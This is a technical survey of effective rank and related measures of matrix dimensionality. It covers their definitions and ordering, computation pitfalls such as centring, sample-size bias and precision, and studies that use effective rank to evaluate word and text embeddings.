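| 0 | arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | geometric | 3.36 | 2.28 |
| 2 | harmonic | 2.91 | 1.77 |
| infinity | smallest | 2 | 1.38 |

The brackets in the column headings contain the reciprocals for the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1.

For orders in between, Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity: The Axiomatic Approach*, shows that D_q is a power mean of the reciprocals with exponent t = 1 − q, meaning the t-th root of the weighted average of their t-th powers. Leinster differentiates the logarithm of this mean with respect to t. The derivative is nonnegative when the weighted average of y log y is at least ȳ log ȳ, where each y is a reciprocal raised to the power t and ȳ is their weighted average. This condition always holds because y log y is convex. So the mean rises with t, and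 D_q falls as q rises, unless all the nonzero shares are equal.

Each column of the table falls from top to bottom for this reason, and each row falls (or stays put) from left to right because γ has gone up. Together they give a chain that holds for any matrix:

stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ entropy form at γ = 2 ≤ effective rank ≤ rank

*MLoRA* (2026), a paper on adapting models to a sequence of tasks, has a lemma that links the effective rank to the participation ratio in this way. Thibeault and colleagues prove that the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value also lies between the stable rank and the effective rank. Its order relative to the other measures between those two depends on the spectrum. It is below the entropy form at γ = 2 for the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1 and above it in the noise example. For the spectrum 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, it is 3, while the participation ratio is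 3.2.

This family may be the natural one. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which brings Hill numbers into machine learning as measures of diversity, lists several axioms that ecologists want such a measure to satisfy. For example, it should lie between one and the number of species, and rearranging the list of species should not change it. Leinster proved that only Hill numbers satisfy all the axioms, but the axioms don't determine the order q. Jost argues for q = 1 because it weights each species exactly by its frequency, while lower orders favour rare species and higher orders favour common ones. It is less clear whether this argument carries over to matrices, because a singular direction has no frequency until we choose γ.

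### Which measure suits which purpose

The choice of version can greatly change the estimated dimension on real data. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, analysed a personality questionnaire with 30 scores for each of 617,180 respondents. For the correlation matrix, the entropy form gave 17.5 dimensions, the order-2 version gave 10.8, and the largest-eigenvalue version gave 4.4.

Del Giudice recommends the entropy form for general use and the order-2 version for a conservative estimate, and considers the largest-eigenvalue version too insensitive for most purposes. For example, the largest-eigenvalue version gives 2 for both the eigenvalues 2, 2, 0, 0 and the eigenvalues 2, 1, 1, 0, although the second set spreads over more directions. The entropy form gives 2 for the first set and 2.83 for the second.

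The main choice is therefore how sensitive the measure should be to small singular values. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which re-examines whether language models give overly similar answers, applies both the entropy form and the participation ratio to the same embeddings. It notes that the two often agree in direction but can differ in size when the spectrum has a heavy tail, because the entropy form responds more to the tail. *BenchScope* (2026) uses the participation ratio to estimate how many independent things a benchmark measures. Overcounting would make a test suite look broader than it is, so the participation ratio is the safer default because it gives the lower number. The entropy form is better for detecting whether a model has lost weak but useful directions, since the participation ratio may barely change when they disappear.

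The measures also differ in how much computation they need. The entropy form needs every singular value. The stable rank needs only the largest singular value, which a few rounds of multiplying a vector by the matrix can approximate, and the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The participation ratio can be computed without any singular values. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) gives it as tr(K)²/tr(K²), where K is a covariance matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Because K is symmetric, tr(K²) is the sum of the squared entries of K.

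Li chose the stable rank because it takes little compute and because it suits the problem Li studies in Muon, a training algorithm that, by Li's analysis, lets a few directions of a weight matrix grow too dominant. Li limits the growth of the largest direction and tracks its share of the output variance, which is one divided by the stable rank when the inputs are isotropic. In one small language model, the limit lowered that share from 0.74 to 0.30 in the layer studied without changing the loss on held-out data. In another model, the component that assigns words to 64 expert sub-networks had collapsed in the first layer, with a top share of 0.995. Measuring only the largest direction's share is enough to detect such a collapse. Li calls the report preliminary, and its theory assumes that rescaling the weights doesn't change the loss, which is only approximately true of real networks.

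Smoothness also matters if the measure is used inside an optimisation. For a matrix with singular values 1 + t and 1 − t, where t is small, the participation ratio is close to 2 − 8t², which has a smooth peak at t = 0. The stable rank is close to 2 − 4|t|, which has a corner at t = 0, where one singular value overtakes the other as the largest. The effective rank is smooth at that point, but its slope becomes infinite as a singular value approaches zero, which setting γ = 2 prevents.

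The stable rank and its relatives are the easiest to prove things about, which is probably why they are popular in theoretical work. Suppose each singular value is half the one before: 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. As the matrix grows, its rank increases without limit, but the stable rank approaches 4/3 and the nuclear norm over the largest value approaches 2. Both limits follow from summing a geometric series. The effective rank approaches 4, though this takes more work to show. Thibeault and colleagues prove that all three stay bounded whenever the singular values decay exponentially.

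Finally, some versions are easier to estimate from noisy measurements. Thépaut and Verzelen consider a p × q matrix observed with independent noise of variance 1 added to each entry. The noise increases the sum of squared entries by pq on average, so we can correct for it by subtracting pq. Similar corrections exist for sums of fourth and other even powers of the singular values, because those sums are polynomials in the entries. The nuclear norm, which is the plain sum of the singular values, is not. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the best possible worst-case error is of the order of 32 for the norms with even powers, but up to 1,000 times that for the nuclear norm, ignoring logarithmic factors. This favours the participation ratio, which uses only second and fourth powers, over any version with γ = 1.

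### One name, several quantities

In statistics and learning theory, "effective rank" often means the trace of a covariance matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue, which equals the stable rank of the centred data matrix. Thépaut and Verzelen attribute an influential use of this ratio to Koltchinskii and Lounici. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) reports the ratio alongside Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, which it calls the "entropy effective rank". More papers could usefully adopt that label.

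*Differential Functionalism* defines effective rank as the participation ratio. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same definition in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, but they express it as a fraction of the network's size and compute it from the strengths of the components that generate the connections, not from the singular values. They also report the ordinary participation ratio, again as a fraction, for the wiring of a fruit fly's central brain. It is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a random matrix of the same size. With 18,028 neurons, 0.18 corresponds to roughly 3,200 directions.

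Some reinforcement-learning papers use "effective rank" for a threshold count, typically the number of largest values needed to reach 99% of the sum of all singular values. Others, such as *SPHERE* (2026), use the entropy form. In the noise example, the threshold count would be 981 and the entropy form would give 197.

Other papers report the entropy without exponentiating it, so when the effective rank doubles from 100 to 200, the reported value rises by only 15%. Jost gives an example from ecology of how this can mislead. Two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each have 50 equally common species and share none. Each community has half the diversity of the two combined but 85% of the entropy, which suggests that the communities are similar.

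### Checklist for comparing two papers

1. Find the formula. An entropy, a ratio and a threshold count can all go by the name "effective rank", and for a threshold count the fraction matters as well.
2. Find the matrix and the exponent together. γ = 2 on a centred data matrix is the same as γ = 1 on its covariance matrix, and a paper may state neither.
3. Check whether the authors exponentiated the entropy, and with which base. An entropy in bits needs 2^H, not e^H. A value below 1 can't be an effective rank in Roy and Vetterli's sense, so it is probably a raw entropy or a fraction of the maximum.
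4. Check whether they centred the data or rescaled the columns. The Hivemind paper got smaller values without centring, because the average direction then dominated the spectrum.
5. Compare the shapes of the matrices. No measure in the family can exceed the smaller side of the matrix. One table in *BenchScope*, for the GAIA benchmark, has 3 rows and 3,098 columns, so a result near 3 is the highest possible, and a low one may only mean that the table has too few rows.

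## Computing the effective rank of a data matrix

Most misleading effective ranks come from the steps before the entropy formula. The same 100-dimensional embeddings can have an effective rank of 2, 58 or 100, depending on γ and on whether we subtract their average first. Too few rows can also lower it. If 768 dimensions are all equally strong, a sample of 768 items gives an effective rank of 466 at γ = 2.

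### The steps in order

1. Choose the matrix that answers the question: a weight matrix, a data matrix of representations, or a Gram matrix (the inner products between all pairs of representations).
2. For representations, run N sampled inputs through the model and stack the results as rows. If the representations might use all D dimensions, N should be at least ten times D.
3. Centre the data by subtracting the average row from every row.
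4. Decide whether every item should count equally. If so, scale each row to length one and centre again.
5. Compute the singular values, raise them to the power γ and divide by their total.
6. Compute the entropy of these shares and exponentiate it.
7. Repeat with random subsets of the rows to see how much the result depends on the sample.

In pseudocode, steps 3 to 6 are:

```
effective_rank(X, gamma, equal_rows):    # X has N rows, D columns
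    X = X - average_row(X)
    if equal_rows:
        divide each row of X by its length
        X = X - average_row(X)
    s = singular_values(X)
    q = s ** gamma
    p = q / sum(q)
    p = the entries of p greater than 0
    return exp(-sum(p * log(p)))
```

*Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) uses the same algorithm with γ = 2, except that it skips row scaling and drops shares below 10⁻¹⁰.

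### Which matrix

We don't need to sample a weight matrix, because we have all of it. We usually don't centre it either, since subtracting the average row would turn it into a different linear map. Its effective rank describes the layer's outputs only when the inputs are isotropic. For real inputs, we can compute the effective rank of the data matrix of the outputs instead.

The Gram matrix XXᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX, so using γ = 1 on the Gram matrix is the same as using γ = 2 on the data. The Gram matrix is convenient when there are fewer items than dimensions. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each of 1,002 people by 30,135 correlations between brain regions. The D×D covariance matrix would take about 7 gigabytes in 64-bit numbers, but the Gram matrix takes 8 megabytes. A Gram matrix can be centred without going back to the data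 by subtracting the row average and column average from each entry, then adding the overall average.

### What centring does

Suppose embeddings have 100 uncorrelated dimensions, each with variance 1, and a mean vector of length 30. The average squared coordinate is 1 + 30² = 901 along the direction of the mean and 1 along each of the other 99 directions. At γ = 2, the mean direction holds 90.1% of the total, and the effective rank is 2.2. At γ = 1, the singular values are proportional to √901 = 30.02 and 1, so the mean direction holds 23% and the effective rank is 58. Centring removes the 900, and the effective rank is then about 100 at both values of γ if there are enough rows.

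| Length of the mean | Uncentred, γ = 1 | Uncentred, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| 10 | 88.2 | 19.4 |
| 30 | 58 | 2.2 |

Here a mean of length 10, about the same as a typical embedding's deviation from the mean, lowers the effective rank at γ = 2 by four fifths. Uncentred results are therefore hard to compare between models, since they may differ only because the models' means differ. Leaving the mean in makes sense when studying the mean itself, for example to see whether all the embeddings point in roughly the same direction.

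Some authors subtract the average of each row instead, which measures a different quantity and generally gives a different value. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* calls the dimensionality after column centring, the method described here, the "task dimensionality" and the dimensionality after row centring the "neuron dimensionality".

### Scaling rows and columns

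Long rows have more influence than short ones because each row contributes in proportion to its squared length. Suppose 10,000 embeddings of length 10 are spread evenly over 100 dimensions, and one more has length 1,000. That row contributes as much to the sum of squares as the other 10,000 together, and it lowers the effective rank at γ = 2 from about 100 to about 20. Centring hardly helps, because one row in 10,001 barely changes the average. Scaling every row to length one brings the effective rank back to almost 100.

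*Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (2024) scales each row to unit length and doesn't centre the rows. The eigenvalues of ZᵀZ/N, where Z holds the N scaled rows, then sum to one and can be used directly as shares. Scaling suits embeddings that people compare by angle, as they often do with sentence embeddings. It discards the rows' lengths, so it is a poor choice if a later layer uses them.

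Dividing each column by its standard deviation is a separate decision, equivalent to replacing the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix. Del Giudice considers it the only reasonable option for variables in incomparable units, such as age, height and income. The columns of an embedding have no units, and rescaling them separately would make the effective rank depend on the choice of axes, so it is usually better not to rescale them.

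### Why small samples give low values

Fill a 1000×1000 matrix with independent Gaussian random numbers. Every direction has the same true variance, so the effective rank ought to be 1,000, but the computed value is about 805 at γ = 1 and 607 at γ = 2. For γ = 2 and N at least D, a simple formula approximates what an isotropic data matrix gives:

effective rank ≈ D · exp(−D/(2N))

For D = 768, the formula gives the third column of this table.

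| Rows N | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 618 | 466 | 384 |
| 7,680 | 758 | 731 | 698 |
| 76,800 | 767 | 764 | 760 |

The formula comes from quantum physics. Page (1993), in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, considered a random state of a quantum system with two parts, of dimension m and n. Such a state is described by an m×n random matrix, and the entropy of the smaller part is the entropy of the matrix's squared singular values, divided by their sum. Page showed that its average is close to log m − m/(2n) when m is large and n is at least m. Setting m = D and n = N and exponentiating gives the formula above. The random numbers in quantum states are complex, but *Quantum chaos, random matrix theory, and statistical mechanics in two dimensions* notes that the average density of eigenvalues is the same for real ones, so for large matrices the result carries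 over to ordinary data.

If N is smaller than D, the formula becomes N · exp(−N/(2D)). For example, 100 inputs to a model with 4,096 dimensions give an effective rank of at most about 99. A result close to N means the sample is too small to determine how many dimensions the model uses.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

This happens because sample variances are uneven even when the true ones are equal. The first principal direction is the one in which the sample varied most, so its variance is too high. The last is the one in which the sample varied least, so its variance is too low. When the data matrix is large and the true variance is 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and fill the range from (1 − √(D/N))² to (1 + √(D/N))². This range is 0 to 4 when N = D, 0.47 to 1.73 when N = 10D, and 0.81 to 1.21 when N = 100D.

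Page's correction follows from this law, as *Exact analytical relation between the entropies and the dominant eigenvalue* (2022) also shows.

1. Write the sample eigenvalues as λ1, …, λD. Their average is 1, so the shares are λ/D, and the entropy is log D minus the average of λ log λ.
2. Near 1, λ log λ is approximately (λ − 1) + (λ − 1)²/2. The first term averages to zero.
3. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law the variance of λ is D/N, so the second term averages to D/(2N). The higher-order terms cancel.

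The same variance explains the last column of the table. The participation ratio is D divided by the average of λ², which gives D/(1 + D/N).

At γ = 1 the shares come from √λ, which is less spread out than λ, so when N is much larger than D the entropy falls short by only about D/(8N), a quarter as much.

### Spectra that are not flat

Real representations are rarely isotropic, and the size of the bias then depends on the spectrum. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* gives a rule for the participation ratio. If both the rows and the columns are random samples from something larger, then on average

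1/measured ≈ 1/rows + 1/columns + 1/true

This is the rule for electrical resistors in parallel. With a true value of 50, 200 rows and 100 columns, the measured value is about 29. In a neural network we can record every neuron, so the column term drops out, and 200 rows give 40. The accuracy then depends on the ratio of rows to the true dimensionality, not the ratio of rows to D. For a representation with 4,096 dimensions and a true participation ratio of 50, about 1,000 rows are enough to bring the measured value within 5% of the true one.

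No equally simple rule covers the entropy form. *The Geometry of Saturation* (Gupta, 2026) derives a bias proportional to 1/N, with a coefficient that depends on the whole spectrum. The paper needs some caution because it also falsely claims that any invertible change of coordinates leaves the effective rank unchanged. For a flat spectrum, though, its coefficient agrees with Page's formula, which gives a shortfall of about D²/(2N) dimensions at large N. By that estimate, getting within one dimension of 768 takes about 295,000 rows.

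Fan and colleagues report the effective rank of their three brain-scan datasets as 6%, 14% and 32% of N, the number of people. These fractions help to show how far the measured effective rank might fall below the true one. In the third dataset, 541 people give an effective rank of 174. If the true spectrum were flat, Page's formula would imply about 212 dimensions, and a long tail of weak directions could make the shortfall larger. In the first dataset, 1,002 people give an effective rank of 62.8, and the same calculation implies about 65 dimensions.

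### Corrections for sample size and noise

One kind of correction adjusts the spectrum first, and any measure of effective rank can then be computed from the result. Del Giudice recommends shrinkage methods, which lower the largest sample eigenvalues and raise the smallest. A method by Ledoit and Wolf works well even when there are as many variables as observations.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* instead corrects the participation ratio directly. The ratio's numerator and denominator are averages of products of matrix entries, and the products that use the same row or column twice bias them. Leaving those products out removes the bias from both averages and takes the same order of computation. The paper tested this on the language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was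 far too low, although its pattern across layers was roughly right. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers. The method doesn't extend to the entropy, which is not a polynomial in the matrix entries.

Noise has the opposite effect and raises the effective rank. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) studies matrices in which each row is a token's average state over a number of contexts. Averaging leaves some noise, which adds roughly the same variance in every direction. For example, if a space of 1,000 dimensions has 10 true directions with variance 1, adding noise with variance 0.01 in every direction raises the participation ratio from 10 to 39 and the entropy form at γ = 2 from 10 to about 194. In that paper, the noise variance differs by a factor of 700 between training runs, so noise alone can make the effective ranks of two models differ.

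To fix this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the covariance between the two sets of averages, in which independent noise cancels. This works for the participation ratio but can fail for the entropy formula, because the resulting matrix can have negative eigenvalues and the logarithm of a negative share is undefined.

### Cost and precision

A full singular value decomposition of an N × D matrix takes a number of operations proportional to ND² when N is larger than D. For N = 40,960 and D = 4,096, ND² is about 690 billion, and the matrix takes up 670 megabytes in 32-bit numbers.

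The usual shortcut is to form the D×D matrix XᵀX and compute its eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values. Forming it also takes on the order of ND² operations, but matrix multiplication is fast on modern hardware, and the program can add up XᵀX batch by batch without storing X. If it also keeps the sum of the rows, it can centre the result at the end. The documentation for scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, describes this method as very efficient for data with few columns and many more rows, but less numerically stable.

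The instability comes from squaring. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, and forming XᵀX squares it. As a forum answer in *When to use SVD and when to use Eigendecomposition for PCA?* explains, this doubles the number of digits lost to rounding. (scikit-learn's documentation gives the effect as a doubling of the condition number, which understates it.)

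Rounding error in XᵀX matters more at γ = 1 than at γ = 2. Suppose a matrix has rank 1 and rounding in 32-bit arithmetic turns 2,000 zero eigenvalues of XᵀX into 10⁻⁷ times the largest. At γ = 2 the effective rank is 1.003, which is close enough to 1. At γ = 1 we have to take square roots of the eigenvalues, so each of the 2,000 false singular values becomes 0.0003 times the largest, and the effective rank is 37. For γ = 1, it is therefore better to decompose X itself or form XᵀX in 64-bit arithmetic.

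Computing only the top singular values saves time on very large matrices but leaves the entropy uncertain. Suppose the largest 100 of 4,096 shares sum to 0.95 and the smallest of those 100 is 0.002. The remaining shares add between 0.31 and 0.56 to the entropy, depending on how the other 0.05 is spread among them, so the highest possible effective rank is 29% above the lowest.

Random probing uses the whole spectrum. Let K be XᵀX divided by the sum of its diagonal entries, and let z be a vector of random signs, +1 or −1. Over many such vectors, the average of zᵀKz approximates the sum of K's eigenvalues, and the average squared length of Kz approximates the sum of their squares, which gives the participation ratio. The entropy at γ = 2 requires the average of −zᵀ(K log K)z. The Lanczos method approximates this from a few dozen multiplications of a vector by K. Each needs only one multiplication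 by X and one by Xᵀ, so the program never has to form K.

γ = 1 is harder, because the square root is very steep near zero and the approximation needs more steps. The advantage that even powers of the singular values have with noisy matrices also seems to hold in research on sketching, as Thépaut and Verzelen mention. Sketching estimates properties of a matrix from a few of its entries or from linear combinations of them.

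### The small constant in the logarithm

Zero shares contribute nothing under Roy and Vetterli's definition, so a program can drop them before taking logs. Many programs add an unnecessary small constant ε instead, because computing log 0 gives an error or an invalid number.

If the constant appears only inside the logarithm, as in p log(p + ε), zero shares still contribute nothing and the effect is negligible. Adding it to the share is riskier. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) does this when measuring image representations, with ε typically 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. With that ε, a rank-1 matrix with 2,048 columns has a computed effective rank of 1.003 instead of 1. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and 4,096 columns, the result would be 1.6.

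### Comparing models of different widths

A wider model can have a higher effective rank simply because it has more dimensions. Dividing by D doesn't fully remove the effect of width when both models get the same number of inputs. With 10,000 rows and γ = 2, the effective rank of an isotropic representation is 96% of its width at 768 dimensions but only 81% at 4,096, so the wider model wrongly appears to use less of its space.

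Using the same ratio of rows to columns for both models removes this difference. With N = 10D, both would give 95%. If that takes too many inputs, one can divide each model's effective rank by that of a Gaussian random matrix of the same shape. This adjustment is exact only for flat spectra. It overcorrects for a model that uses a small part of its dimensions, because the bias is then smaller.

### Error bars

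Error bars can be estimated by computing the effective rank of random subsets of the rows and reporting the standard deviation. The Llama 3 test used 50 subsets. No subset should contain the same row twice. The standard bootstrap draws N rows with replacement, so each sample includes only about 63% of the original rows, which lowers the effective rank.

The rows should also be independent. Neighbouring words in a text have related representations, so 10,000 words from 20 documents contain less information than 10,000 words from 10,000 documents. The Llama 3 test took only the last token of each sentence.

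Error bars from subsets don't show the bias. For an isotropic 768×768 matrix, the result varies by about one dimension from sample to sample, but the bias is 302 dimensions. A better check is to compute the effective rank at several sample sizes. Garrido and colleagues did so for 2,048-dimensional representations and found that 10,000 images gave over 95% of the final value.

If the effective rank is still rising with sample size, two sample sizes are enough for a rough extrapolation. When the bias in the entropy is proportional to 1/N, halving the sample doubles the bias, so the limit is the square of the full-sample effective rank, divided by the half-sample effective rank. In the isotropic example with D = 768, 7,680 rows give 730.5 and 3,840 rows give 694.9, so the extrapolated value is 730.5²/694.9, or about 768.

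## Judging word embeddings by their effective rank

Testing word embeddings normally requires labelled data, such as pairs of words that people have rated for similarity. The effective rank can be computed from the embeddings alone, in seconds for 200,000 words. If it also predicted how useful the embeddings are, developers could train hundreds of versions and pick the best without testing them. In 2020 two groups studied this possibility on embeddings that give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Both found correlations, but later work on text embeddings from language models gives reasons to doubt that a higher effective rank means better embeddings.

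### The usual tests

An intrinsic test compares the geometry of the embeddings with human judgement. In a similarity test, people rate the similarity of pairs of words, such as the 353 pairs in WordSim-353, and researchers check whether the highly rated pairs also have vectors that point in similar directions. They usually measure this with cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the human ratings and the vector similarities order the pairs. An analogy test measures how often the embeddings correctly complete analogies such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy". A categorisation test clusters words by their vectors and compares the clusters with groups that people made.

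A downstream test feeds the embeddings to another model, such as one that finds names of people and places in text. Such a test is closer to what users care about, but it is slow because each set of embeddings requires training a new model.

### 140 FastText embeddings

Torregrossa, Claveau and colleagues (2020), in *On the Correlation of Word Embedding Evaluation Metrics*, trained 140 sets of embeddings with FastText, which learns vectors for words and parts of words by predicting neighbouring words. They drew the settings at random, with 20 to 150 dimensions, a window of 2 to 24 neighbouring words, and one to five passes through the training text, which was 10%, 25% or all of Wikipedia.

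They computed the effective rank of each set of embeddings from the vectors of the 200,000 most frequent words, then scored the set on 15 tests. Seven tested similarity, two tested analogy and three tested categorisation. The other three were downstream tasks: finding names in news text, rating the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news articles by topic. They kept the network design the same within each downstream task, so that only the embeddings varied.

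Their "powered effective rank" is the version with an adjustable exponent γ. They tried γ from 0.1 to 2.9 in steps of 0.2, which skips Roy and Vetterli's γ = 1 but includes 0.9 and 1.1. They also tried the empirical dimension, a measure from computer vision by Poling and Lerman. With a parameter r between 0 and 1, it is

edim = ‖σ‖_r / ‖σ‖_(r/(1 − r)), where ‖σ‖_r = (σ1^r + σ2^r + …)^(1/r)

The empirical dimension of k equal singular values is k. It is the Hill number of order 1/(1 − r) for shares with exponent γ = r, so both the exponent and the order increase with r. At r = 1 it is the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. For singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the empirical dimension is 3.66 at r = 0.5 and 2 at r = 1, while the powered effective rank at γ = 2.5 is 1.89.

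For suitable parameters, both measures had positive rank correlations with most of the tests. Torregrossa and colleagues call the correlations with downstream tasks moderate and show the coefficients only as colours in a heat map. The sets with the highest values tended to score best. Another label-free measure, based on distances to nearest neighbours, did not correlate well with the tests.

The 15 tests provide fewer than 15 independent confirmations, because many of the intrinsic tests had correlations above 0.9 with each other. Torregrossa and colleagues regard only seven of the 15 as clearly distinct: the three downstream tasks, both analogy tests, one categorisation test and the similarity test for rare words.

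From these results they proposed pushing embeddings towards orthogonality during training, because both measures are highest when all the singular values are equal. In their example of two vectors of equal length, the effective rank of the pair is 1.93 at γ = 1 and 1.75 at γ = 2 when the angle between them is 60 degrees, and 2 for both values of γ when it is 90 degrees. The example is slightly misleading for a real vocabulary, because 200,000 word vectors cannot all be perpendicular to each other in 150 dimensions. Equal singular values make the columns of the matrix, not the rows, perpendicular and equally long.

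Torregrossa and colleagues did not train any embeddings this way, and noted that the size of the matrix would make such training slow. They also advised developers to tune embeddings on the final task where possible. They restricted their conclusions to embeddings from a single algorithm because an earlier comparison of different algorithms had found no correlations between intrinsic and downstream scores.

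### Dimensions, noise and compression

The effective rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions, and the number of dimensions itself affects test scores. Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, explain why. They compare a trained embedding Ê that has k dimensions with an ideal embedding E that has d dimensions and comes from noise-free word statistics. The error is the difference between the two Gram matrices. In the simplest case, where both embeddings have perpendicular columns of length one, the squared error is

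d − k + 2‖ÊᵀE⊥‖²

The term d − k is the signal lost by using too few dimensions. The other term measures how far noise has tilted the trained directions out of the ideal space (E⊥ is the part of the space that E does not cover). This second term grows with k, so the best number of dimensions lies between too few to express all the relations between words and so many that they fit noise.

In the FastText experiment, the number of dimensions varied by a factor of 7.5, which could by itself have produced a correlation between effective rank and test scores. For example, if the number of dimensions had a correlation of 0.9 with effective rank and 0.5 with test scores, then effective rank and test scores would have a correlation of about 0.45 even with no other connection.

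Torregrossa and colleagues knew of this problem, and for their detailed plots they chose r = 1 and γ = 2.5 partly because the resulting measure had a low correlation with the number of dimensions. That reduces the effect but may not remove it. They also chose these values using the same 140 embeddings and 15 tests that they then plotted, so the plots probably look better than plots of new data would. Comparing embeddings with the same number of dimensions would have been a cleaner test.

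A high effective rank does not guarantee good embeddings. A 200,000 × 100 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has an effective rank above 99.9 out of 100 for every exponent that Torregrossa and colleagues tried, but it contains no information about words, and its expected score on a similarity test is zero. Training normally starts from random numbers, so an untrained embedding has an effective rank close to the maximum, even though Torregrossa and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign of too little training.

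The effective rank can still be useful for comparing trained embeddings. A very low value means that a few directions dominate, which may be worth investigating, but a high value means only that the vectors spread out, which both meaning and noise can cause.

Torregrossa and colleagues also credit Roy and Vetterli with showing that the effective rank is close to the smallest number of dimensions that can store the vectors with little error. Roy and Vetterli did not show this, because Campbell's theorem does not give the number of dimensions a single matrix needs. Torregrossa and colleagues mention that the effective rank sometimes overestimates this number, so they also considered the empirical dimension.

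### The effective condition number

Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret is in the Spectra*, used the effective rank to decide which singular values to ignore. They wanted to predict how well aligning the embeddings of two languages works for translating words. The standard method takes a few thousand known translations, finds the rotation that best maps the vectors of the words in one language onto those of their translations, and translates a new word by rotating its vector and finding the nearest word in the other language.

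Dubossarsky and colleagues expected embeddings with a high condition number (σ1/σd for d singular values) to be harder to align, because such a matrix can amplify small errors. Because the smallest singular value may be mostly noise, they rounded the effective rank down to a whole number m and used σ1/σm instead, which they called the effective condition number. For singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the effective rank of 3.36 becomes 3, and the effective condition number is 4/1 = 4.

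The study combined the condition numbers of each pair of languages by taking their harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller of the two. For example, condition numbers of 10 and 40 give 16. The embeddings were 300-dimensional FastText vectors for the 200,000 most frequent words of each language, scaled to length one and centred.

They tested the measure on word translation for 556 language pairs from the PanLex, MUSE and GTrans collections. They also used published results on machine translation, dependency parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and part-of-speech tagging. The table gives Pearson correlations between each condition number and task performance. The word translation rows are for the standard supervised method.

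| Task | Language pairs | Ordinary condition number | Effective condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word translation, PanLex | 420 | −0.66 | −0.79 |
| Word translation, MUSE | 108 | −0.58 | −0.46 |
| Word translation, GTrans | 28 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| Machine translation into English | 54 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Dependency parsing | 930 | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 840 | −0.41 | −0.44 |

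The correlations are negative because languages with higher condition numbers had worse results. The harmonic mean measures how fragile the two embeddings are, and fragile embeddings are harder to align. Dubossarsky and colleagues instead explain the sign by calling the measure a distance, so that a high value means dissimilar languages. This isn't quite right, because two languages with identical spectra and condition numbers of 50 would get a value of 50.

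The effective version did better on PanLex and GTrans with every translation method. On MUSE it did worse with two methods and the same with the third. The evidence is also weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because the 420 PanLex pairs come from only 29 languages and the value for a pair is the same in both directions of translation.

Dubossarsky and colleagues also used the singular value gap, which adds up the squared differences between the logarithms of the two languages' matching singular values and does not involve the effective rank. Its correlation was −0.60 on MUSE and −0.79 on dependency parsing, and they found it more stable across tasks than the effective condition number.

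The rounding step is hard to justify in general. The effective rank is the number of equal singular values that would have the same entropy, and it does not mark where the significant singular values end. For the spectrum 8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, the effective rank is 1.22, which rounds down to 1. The effective condition number is then σ1/σ1 = 1, the best possible value, while the ordinary condition number is 80. The method can also fail to remove noise. With ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.01, the effective rank is 197, so the effective condition number is computed from one of the small values and equals the ordinary condition number, 100.

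Rounding down also makes the effective condition number jump. The effective rank of the spectrum 1, 0.147, 0.147 is just above 2, which gives an effective condition number of 6.8. Lowering the two small values to 0.146 brings the effective rank just below 2 and the effective condition number down to 1. Such jumps hardly matter if the spectrum falls gradually over 300 dimensions, because neighbouring singular values are then almost equal. So rounding probably did little harm in this study. Dubossarsky and colleagues show that ignoring the end of the spectrum often helps. But they report no comparison with a simple fixed cut-off, such as the 250th singular value, so it is still unclear whether the effective rank is a good way to choose the cut-off.

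### Effective rank in newer text embeddings

Both studies used static embeddings, which language models have largely replaced. A language model computes a word's vector from its context, and dedicated embedding models produce one vector for a whole sentence or document. Search engines use embedding models to find documents whose vectors are close to the query's.

Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *From Topology to Retrieval*, asked a question similar to Torregrossa's about 27 embedding models and 11 search datasets. They computed the effective rank with γ = 2 on the centred data, then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict search quality from the geometry of the embeddings. With the effective rank alone, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the share of relevant documents among the top 20 results. The correlation was 0.34 with the next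 best single measure and 0.70 with all the measures together.

The number of dimensions is a problem here too. The models had between 384 and 4,096 dimensions, and effective ranks across models and datasets ranged from 60 to 2,572. Rottach and colleagues found that effective rank was highly correlated with the number of dimensions, which they named as a plausible confounder. Larger embeddings had higher effective ranks but were less isotropic. A larger embedding can have more strong directions than a smaller one and still leave a larger part of its space unused.

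Two details of the method make 0.47 harder to interpret. First, the random forest was tested on new datasets but not on new models. In 39% of cases, against 4% for guessing, the effective rank alone was enough to identify which of the 27 models had produced an embedding. A forest could therefore partly recognise a model and predict its usual performance. Second, the smallest dataset has about 3,600 documents, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of some models, so the number of documents limits the effective rank there.

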